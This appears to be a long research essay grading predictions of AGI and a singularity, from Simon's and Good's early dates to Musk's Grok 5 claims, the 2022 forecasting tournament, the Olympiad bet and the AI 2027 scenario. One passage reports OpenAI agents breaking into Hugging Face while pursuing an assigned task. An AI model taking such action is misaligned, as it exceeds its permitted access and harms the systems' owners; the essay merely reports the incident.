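The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets tasks that only some people can do. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to ask difficult questions. It must also assemble a complicated model car, solve programming problems, and answer questions in dozens of subjects with at least 75% accuracy in each and 90% on average. Both questions require a single integrated system that can explain what it is doing, so a developer can't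 just bundle together a chess program, a chatbot and a robot.

The criteria for weakly general AI leave out most of what people do at work, such as long projects, dealing with colleagues or learning a new job. Three of the four tasks are also fixed targets that a developer can prepare for. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges who try to catch the system out.

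Elsewhere, the criteria are stricter than they need to be. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. Somebody also has to show one system doing all four tasks. A very capable model could therefore fail to settle the question because of its training data, or because nobody had it play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The harder question adds physical work, which Musk's definition does not require, so a Grok 5 that met his definition could fail because it can't build the car. The question still doesn't test long projects or learning on the job. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raised the worry that a model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might pass. A handful of traders gave a 76% chance that the criteria would prove too weak, but the market's creator would settle it by whether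 they felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

Neither question tests whether an AI can improve AI, so even a yes to both would be weak evidence of a singularity. Both are about the first such system from any developer. A forecaster could use their tasks for a claim about Grok 5, but would have to add the program's name, a deadline and a rule for settling the claim if Grok 5 is never released.

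### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some claims have no test. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole past which nothing can return.) In January 2026 Musk posted "we have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity", as quoted by Electrek (2026). A month later he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to*).

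Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk wrote much the same on X. On 20 November, an Anthropic researcher announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days later Musk posted again, without saying which model he meant: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026)).

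These posts are hard to reconcile with his claims about Grok 5. If machines smarter than people drive the singularity, and it began in January, AGI should already have existed in September, when he said it would be Grok 5. He may be using "singularity" for a period that starts before AGI, which would be much less dramatic than what the word usually means.

It is hard to think of an observation that would count against Altman's version. He concedes in his essay that people still die of disease and that robots do not yet walk the streets, and he expects the change to be gradual. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that on this view people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. But if, for example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make it more likely that a singularity has begun, then a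 year without such a result should make it at least slightly less likely.

The critics offer tests for a singularity. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it would involve people losing control of an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July did not meet that test, because they were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Marcus considered several definitions, including technology growing beyond human control, people merging with computers, and Good's machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. He concluded that AI had met none of them.

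Some objections depend heavily on the definition. Marcus mentioned companies that had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now hiring again. That is evidence against a transformed economy, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside the laboratories long before most employers noticed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered Musk's November post by asking how there could be superintelligence without fully self-driving cars, when most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026)). This is a good objection to calling AI superior to people at everything, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion, because a machine could be brilliant at AI research and still be very bad at driving.

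How much AI research still depends on people is more relevant to an explosion. In August 2026, people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). If "singularity" means AI improving itself with little human help, it had not begun by then.

Altman's claim could become a forecast if he named a measurement and a date. One candidate is the survey question mentioned earlier, whether the growth rate of effective compute will triple by 2029. If the rate does not triple, the claim that takeoff had started by June 2025 would count as wrong. Altman might reply that a gentle takeoff doesn't require anything to triple. He could then choose a smaller increase, as long as AI progress at its old pace would fall short of it.

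## How predicted arrival dates for human-level AI have fared

Some founders of AI research predicted dates for human-level AI, and most of those dates passed decades ago. Their forecasts were for the whole field, so they are only indirect evidence about any one program, but they do show how experts fared when they committed to a date.

### The famous early predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America on behalf of himself and Allen Newell. The two had helped to write a program that proved mathematical theorems. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem and compose music that critics took seriously, and that programs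 would become a normal way to state theories in psychology.

The chess prediction is the easiest to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out, so it took almost forty years instead of the ten Simon predicted. The music prediction is harder to settle. Simon said in the same speech that a computer in Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting. Depending on how strict the critic was, that prediction could have counted as fulfilled within the ten years or only decades later. In an email exchange with a philosopher (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

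None of the four predictions gave a date for human-level AI. Simon expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", but he set no deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions in work for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a reason why people connect the four predictions with human-level AI. Many early researchers thought that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intellect, so those who expected a chess champion in ten years expected machines to do everything else not much later.

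Simon set a clearer deadline in his best-known sentence, where he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980, when machines could do very little of that work. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This defence is weaker than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage even over a machine that does everything better, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him. Simon wrote that machines would be technologically able to do all the work and that economics would leave some of it to people.

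I. J. Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion", made the early forecasts most relevant to a singularity. He revised his dates in print, as the table shows.

| Made | Forecaster | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972 to 1989 |
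| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that learns its own construction and designs a better one | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | A machine that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | Few areas of intellect remain beyond machines "within a generation" | About 1997, if a generation is 30 years |
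| 1970 | Good | The same machine as in 1965, in 1994 give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

None of these predictions came true on time. Good was the most careful of the four men. He gave ranges, and he made his 1959 guess conditional on anyone building such a brain within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on". In 1962 he estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. But his ranges were too narrow, and between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved about fifteen years later.

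The most extreme early date is probably not genuine. In a 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky, a founder of the field, as promising a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Within months it would teach itself to genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". If genuine, this was a forecast of a hard takeoff by about 1978.

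Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI that describe his written protest at the time, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The quotation should not count as Minsky's forecast, but he wasn't a cautious forecaster even without it, since he wrote the 1967 prediction in the table under his own name. He later recalled believing that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", a saying of his colleague John McCarthy, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man using such a line before 1977.

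Other scientists were unconvinced at the time. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" he answered. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines getting smarter than people was a long way off, if it ever came. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits he can't know how the arguments would have struck him without hindsight.

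### Builders on their own projects

Claims about a single project are closer to Musk's claim about Grok 5. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. This is a goal rather than a probability, and Moravec was describing it 25 years later. By 1977 McCarthy was asking for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and said such a machine would take five to 500 years. His forecast depended more on new ideas than on funding, and its range was so wide that only a success before 1982 or a wait beyond 2477 would contradict it.

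Around 1983, Douglas Lenat estimated that Cyc, his common-sense project, would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, according to a profile quoted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. Another profile, *DOUG LENAT*, opens with him asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works". He presumably also meant Cyc, since the profile's subtitle is "a twenty year bet".

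The 10 to 20 percent estimate is best read as conditional on funding, because it assumes the project gets its money and two decades of work. If Lenat had thought in 1983 that he had an even chance of finding a sponsor, his overall chance of success would have been 5 to 10 percent. The range of 2 to 10 percent happens to include the 5% that Wired reported for Eurisko, but changing the way the world works is a much less extreme outcome than a singularity.

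Lenat's probability estimate held up better than his schedule. He began in 1984, so his twenty years ran out in 2004. In *CYC* (1990), Lenat and Guha argued that the project might conclude in about five more years. Lenat was still working on it when MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) reported its commercial launch, which he attributed partly to "the doneness of Cyc". There seems to have been no agreed test of success. If Cyc counts as a failure, his forecast of 10 to 20 percent gets a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.04, which is good.

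It is unclear how early he held these modest views. Lenat (1995) recalled starting "knowing we had little chance of success", but he wrote that eleven years into the project, when low expectations had become convenient. Whatever he believed in 1984, he said that such a small chance was worth taking.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

A few famous quotations can support almost any view of how well experts predict AI, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

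Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year a forecaster gave with a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. He did not adjust dates that forecasters had given for AI slightly below human level or far above it. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an endpoint.

Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart, in which case at least one of the two must be wrong by 25 years or more. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because experts tend to do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets almost no feedback.

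They also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The predictions didn't support this, since only 12 of the 55 whose authors' life expectancy they could estimate put AI within five years of the author's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, which was the most common range but only about a third of the total.

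Their most quoted finding was that expert predictions could not be told apart from those of laymen. Of the 33 predictions they counted as non-expert, 13 also fell between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the graphs for the two groups looked almost identical. If experts know something useful about when AI will arrive, we would expect their predictions to differ from everyone else's.

That finding came from misreading a spreadsheet. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight options. That label was applied to 62 predictions, the same as the reported number of experts. It seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought.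 Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

The resulting groups made little sense. Ray Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both, because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, while Darrach, the journalist with the disputed Minsky quotation, was among the experts.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, separating people who work specifically on AGI from other AI researchers.

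| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

With the mislabelled column corrected, the groups look different. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". This preference is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists and fairly weak among other AI researchers. The correction does not affect the huge disagreement over dates, which never depended on that column. The Maes-Garreau law also still fails. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is almost exactly zero.

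The correction does not prove that experts are good at predicting arrival dates. Their answers may differ because of knowledge or temperament, and the data can't separate the two. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) examined five well-known cases in detail and again found experts overconfident. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) is milder. It accepts that many individual dates must be wrong by decades, but allows that their overall spread may still be informative.

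Another of the 2012 arguments has a fault unrelated to the spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions already proved wrong looked much like the rest, and concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. But short-range predictions fail first, so they are overrepresented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that if the failures do resemble the full set, later predictions must differ from earlier ones. It is more useful to compare earlier and later predictions directly, and in the cleaned data those made before and after 2000 seem to place AI about equally far ahead.

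### What computer scientists expected in 1972

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence makes the early optimists look less typical of their time. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported the poll, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes it. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number who chose each of the five answers for when AI would reach an adult human level.

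| Time to human-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Of the 63 who answered, 46 (73%) expected to wait more than twenty years. Only one chose ten years or less. Two years earlier, *Life* had told its readers to expect such a machine within eight years. Grace (2015) noted in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong.

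Nobody seems to have asked the survey's respondents how confident they were. The form offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so a person who expected AI in 35 years had to choose an answer that was 15 years off. The most popular answer, more than fifty years, covers every date from 2023 onward. The twenty people who chose fifty years were in effect predicting 2022, which will have been a remarkably good guess if human-level AI comes within the next few years.

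The survey's results differ greatly from published predictions. The cleaned dataset has six predictions from before 1980, and all six are shorter than the median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The survey covers about ten times as many people and gives a median of fifty years. The field had seen some disappointments by the time of the survey, so part of the gap may reflect lessons learned since the 1950s. But the people who published dates in those years were probably also more optimistic than their colleagues.

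### Why early dates are over-represented

Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that two selection effects would produce such a gap, because people who already expect fast progress are more likely to choose a career in AI, and the most hopeful of those are more likely to work on AGI. Some of the optimism that seems to come from their expertise would then have been there before they entered the field.

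These gaps are upper limits on the bias, because AGI researchers may also know something that the others don't. The samples are also tiny, with 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and only 6 outsiders. AI Impacts estimates that the bias could account for a difference of roughly two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers.

The other effect is that people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish their predictions. Someone who expects it in ten years has an exciting book to write and an urgent reason to write it, while someone who expects it in a century will probably write about something else. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people who collect predictions can make this bias worse. Kurzweil has bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original collection recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction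 but left out Kapor's.

If researchers who hold a minority view are more willing to publish it, it can look like the majority view. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years and half of them say so in public, while only a tenth of the other 80 publish their views. Readers will find ten early predictions and eight late ones, and will wrongly conclude that most researchers expect human-level AI within twenty years.

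Surveys reduce this problem because they ask everyone, usually in private. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and estimated that the dates in the statements were too early by less than a decade. The evidence is rough: of the four comparisons that gave a single figure, three had survey dates that were later, by 7, 11 and 23 years, and one had a survey date 2 years earlier. Predicting a distant date can also be convenient. Powell (2023) argues that AI researchers at a 1972 conference were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate about how their work would affect society.

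The people who gather predictions also influence which ones get counted. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the cleaned dataset came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, or one interview series from 2011 and 2012. The futurists included Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that commissioned the collection. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, so even the original 95 were a small share of those published.

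Writers who want to show that AI experts are foolish have little reason to quote Shannon, so the predictions quoted later are an even narrower selection. The collectors found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, so the idea that experts have always placed AI twenty years away should be treated with some care. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks, and many researchers had become wary of promising more.

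### What the failures imply for short deadlines

The failed predictions are less independent than they look. Good, Simon and Minsky all missed because nobody had built human-level AI by the end of the century, so their misses should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence. The shared failure still discredits the confidence of those who relied on early successes in chess or theorem proving, but it is much weaker evidence about what a later machine can do.

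The absence of human-level AI also counts more against forecasts with shorter deadlines. Suppose someone believes that each year has the same chance of bringing human-level AI, and their median wait is always twenty years. They would put that chance at about 3.4% a year. They could say "twenty years" in 1960, 1980 and 2000 without being dishonest or careless, and would have given sixty years without success a one in eight chance. Someone whose median was always five years would have given the same outcome a one in 4,096 chance. The record is therefore strong evidence against the views of people who kept expecting AI within about five years, but only weak evidence against the views of those who kept saying twenty. The real chance surely changed as computers improved, so neither calculation gives a probability for the next decade.

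The founders were also more confident in their deadlines than Musk, who gave only a 10% chance. Minsky wrote that he was "convinced", and Simon said without qualification what machines would be able to do. If fifteen forecasters had each given their deadline a 10% chance, and the cases were independent, all fifteen would miss about a fifth of the time, and more often if the cases were linked, as these were. A long list of missed dates is therefore good evidence that forecasters who were sure of them were overconfident, but it can't show that 10% was too high.

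## How forecasts falling due from 2022 to 2026 came out

The founders of AI mostly predicted dates without giving probabilities, and nobody had a test for the machines they predicted. Since 2020, many forecasters have given probabilities for results that can be checked, and enough deadlines have passed to compare two kinds of forecast. An arrival claim is a prediction that AGI, or something close to it, will exist by a certain date. A benchmark forecast is an estimate of how likely an AI system is to reach a stated score on a stated test by a certain date. Recent arrival claims have tended to be too early, while benchmark forecasts made several years ahead have tended to be too late.

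### Arrival claims by the heads of AI companies

Company leaders talk about AGI constantly but seldom give a deadline. The table lists five claims whose deadlines have passed.

| Made | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, Musk in a newspaper interview | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | Did not happen |
| August 2023, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, on a podcast | In two or three years, a model could seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Arguably happened |
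| April 2024, Musk in an interview on X | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 at the latest | Did not happen |
| December 2024, Musk in a post on X | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | December 2025 | Did not happen |
| January 2025, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, in an essay | AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | December 2025 | Partly happened |

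None of these claims came with a test, so the last column is a matter of judgment. For Musk's claims, the best evidence is what he said later. In October 2025, he gave Grok 5 only a 10% chance of reaching AGI. In June 2026, he said that AI smarter than humans in every way was probably no more than a year or two away. He had given about the same wait in April 2024, 26 months earlier.

Amodei and Altman said "could" and "may", so no outcome could have proved them wrong. Amodei also set a much lower bar than AGI, because a model can converse well for an hour and still be unable to do most jobs. As for Altman's agents, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that general computer-using assistants struggled to gain widespread use in 2025. Coding agents did much better, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than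 $500 million a year.

Some well-known forecasts have not yet fallen due. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 AI models would do the work of an AI researcher. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, from mid-2026, leaves that prediction open. It marks as wrong his prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead, because the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind.

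Even ordinary predictions for the next twelve months often fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The report grades its own predictions, and without probabilities, the results can't show whether anyone was overconfident. But they suggest that when a well-informed person makes an interesting one-year prediction without giving a probability, it has a roughly even chance of coming true.

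### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another to change their forecasts. The institute ran it partly to learn whether people who are accurate about the next few years hold different views from others about the long run.

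Thirty-eight of the questions had an answer by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
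| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about one in 32,000, and the experts' to about one in 500. Those figures greatly exaggerate the error because the results were not independent. Language models improved quickly, which raised all the scores at once, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. Someone who had given such a surge a 10% chance, and expected all four results if it came, could have given the whole set nearly 10%.

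Across the 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, partly because the superforecasters overestimated climate technology by less than the experts did. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters were also closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They seem to have expected less change than the experts across subjects, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. If so, their low numbers for AI reflected a general habit more than a judgment about AI.

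That habit is usually a good one. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about improbable events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicts no change would also have been right about singularities so far, but it would miss the first one.

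The tournament gives little help in choosing whose long-run forecasts to trust, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One question about AGI's arrival, due in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The superforecasters' estimate of only 2.3% for the Olympiad result is a weak reason to raise their 1%, because passing a mathematics contest and satisfying Bostrom are very different events, and they could be badly wrong about one and right about the other.

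The institute has since surveyed a newer panel of experts. In 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

### A small probability that came true

The Olympiad result also settled a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected AI to advance more smoothly. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would earn gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as 16%.

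In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-level scores. One reader doubted whether the result met the terms of the bet, but a Manifold market on the question later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it. Yudkowsky's log loss was 1.8 and Christiano's was 2.5. The superforecasters had given 2.3% on a very similar question, for a loss of 3.8. A reader who had guessed 30% did better than all of them, with a loss of 1.2.

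The public challenge Yudkowsky was discussing required the winning system to be open source before the contest began. He noticed this, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and restated his forecast as one about technical capability by the end of 2025. His forecast would have failed under the original wording because the companies had not released the systems that reached gold.

Christiano was right about a harder event. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He defined this as the sixth problem, or the third if the sixth was geometry or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, when a Google system solved the sixth problem but not the third. In 2025 the gold-level systems solved the first five problems but missed the sixth. Someone who remembered only that "AI beat the Olympiad"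 would wrongly count this forecast as a failure too.

He had doubled his 4% estimate to 8% for gold because medals depend partly on luck. Contestants sometimes need to solve only four of the six problems for gold, and an AI had four years to get a set of problems that suited it. A reader who had helped judge a similar competition thought the two probabilities should be much further apart, since programs could already solve most geometry problems by brute calculation, and the outcome fits that view.

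Christiano also wrote in advance how much the result should change people's minds. If an AI got gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If it didn't, Christiano would earn an eighth of a bit, or about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight. By the same arithmetic, about fourteen programs would have to fail to start a singularity before someone who gave each a 0.2% chance of starting one earned twice the weight of someone who gave each a 5% chance. One reader thought a factor of two was far too much for a bet that neither man had researched carefully, and suggested 1.05. Christiano largely agreed that people should not apply the formula mechanically.

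His other commitments concerned AI in general. He expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, roughly doubling the odds, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few forecasters have said beforehand what a benchmark result would mean for their view of a takeoff. Doing so makes the result much harder to dismiss afterwards.

The Olympiad result shows that a dramatic event given a single-digit probability can happen, but it isn't a close parallel to a singularity. Everyone knew that people could win gold, the problems had clear answers, and several readers in 2022 thought the chance was well above 16%. The Manifold market stood at 58% before one trader pushed it down to 40%. For Eurisko or Grok 5, nobody had a comparable way to judge how far the program was from starting a singularity.

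### Forecasts made one year ahead

Forecasts with a shorter horizon did better. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI's progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of 421 people with what happened. Half of these people expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

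The median forecast was almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks scored so that 1 is the level of human experts, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. The median forecast was too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions (62% forecast, 82% actual). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the forecast was 88% and the best system scored 80.9%.

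So benchmark forecasts are not always too low. The tournament participants forecast three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released, while the newsletter's readers forecast one year ahead and knew the latest scores. The readers were also unusually enthusiastic about AI. Both differences probably helped, but we can't separate their effects using these two studies. Even short-range forecasts can be too low. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a prediction made in mid-January, about how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, already looked clearly too cautious in early March.

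People who expected AI to outdo all human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on these questions as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still expect AGI much later, because they think the scores are a poor measure of ability at real work. This seriously limits the use of benchmark forecasting records to judge claims about when AGI will arrive, since a forecaster could be excellent at predicting scores and have no special insight into AGI's timing.

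The readers did worse on events outside the laboratory. Although they were very optimistic about AI, they predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

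*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. It includes many predictions that people can check. The AI Futures Project grades a prediction by estimating how fast the predicted quantity has moved compared with the scenario. A score of 1 means the quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means it has moved at half the expected speed.

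In early 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions for 2025 had run at about 65% of the expected speed. The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

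The 65% depends heavily on how the authors combined the results. They averaged by category because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. An error in a published graph also affected the comparison. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of programming tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. This measure grew at 1.04 times the speed in the authors' model but only 0.66 times the speed in the published graph. Critics could fairly judge them by the graph, but the model is the better guide to how well they understood the trend.

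In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as a single figure. Part of the rise may come from their dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench prediction that had done so badly. They also reported clear misses. The scenario had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this. Public attention to AI, as measured by the survey they had chosen, had not grown at all.

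The same group reversed its assessment three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. They calculated that AI's contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would contribute this much by November.

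Progress that was running at three-quarters of the forecast speed in August could hardly have been five months ahead of the forecast in November on the same measure. The August grade covered revenue, computing power and much else, including AI's contribution to research, which had fallen well behind schedule. The authors now think that contribution is ahead of schedule. Research may have sped up that much, or one of the estimates may be well off. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, there would be much less of a speedup to explain.

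The scenario's accuracy also does not measure the accuracy of its authors' probabilities. Lifland's median for when AI would surpass the best programmers was 2030, while the scenario put it in 2027, so he expected slower progress than the scenario described.

### Estimates that moved in both directions

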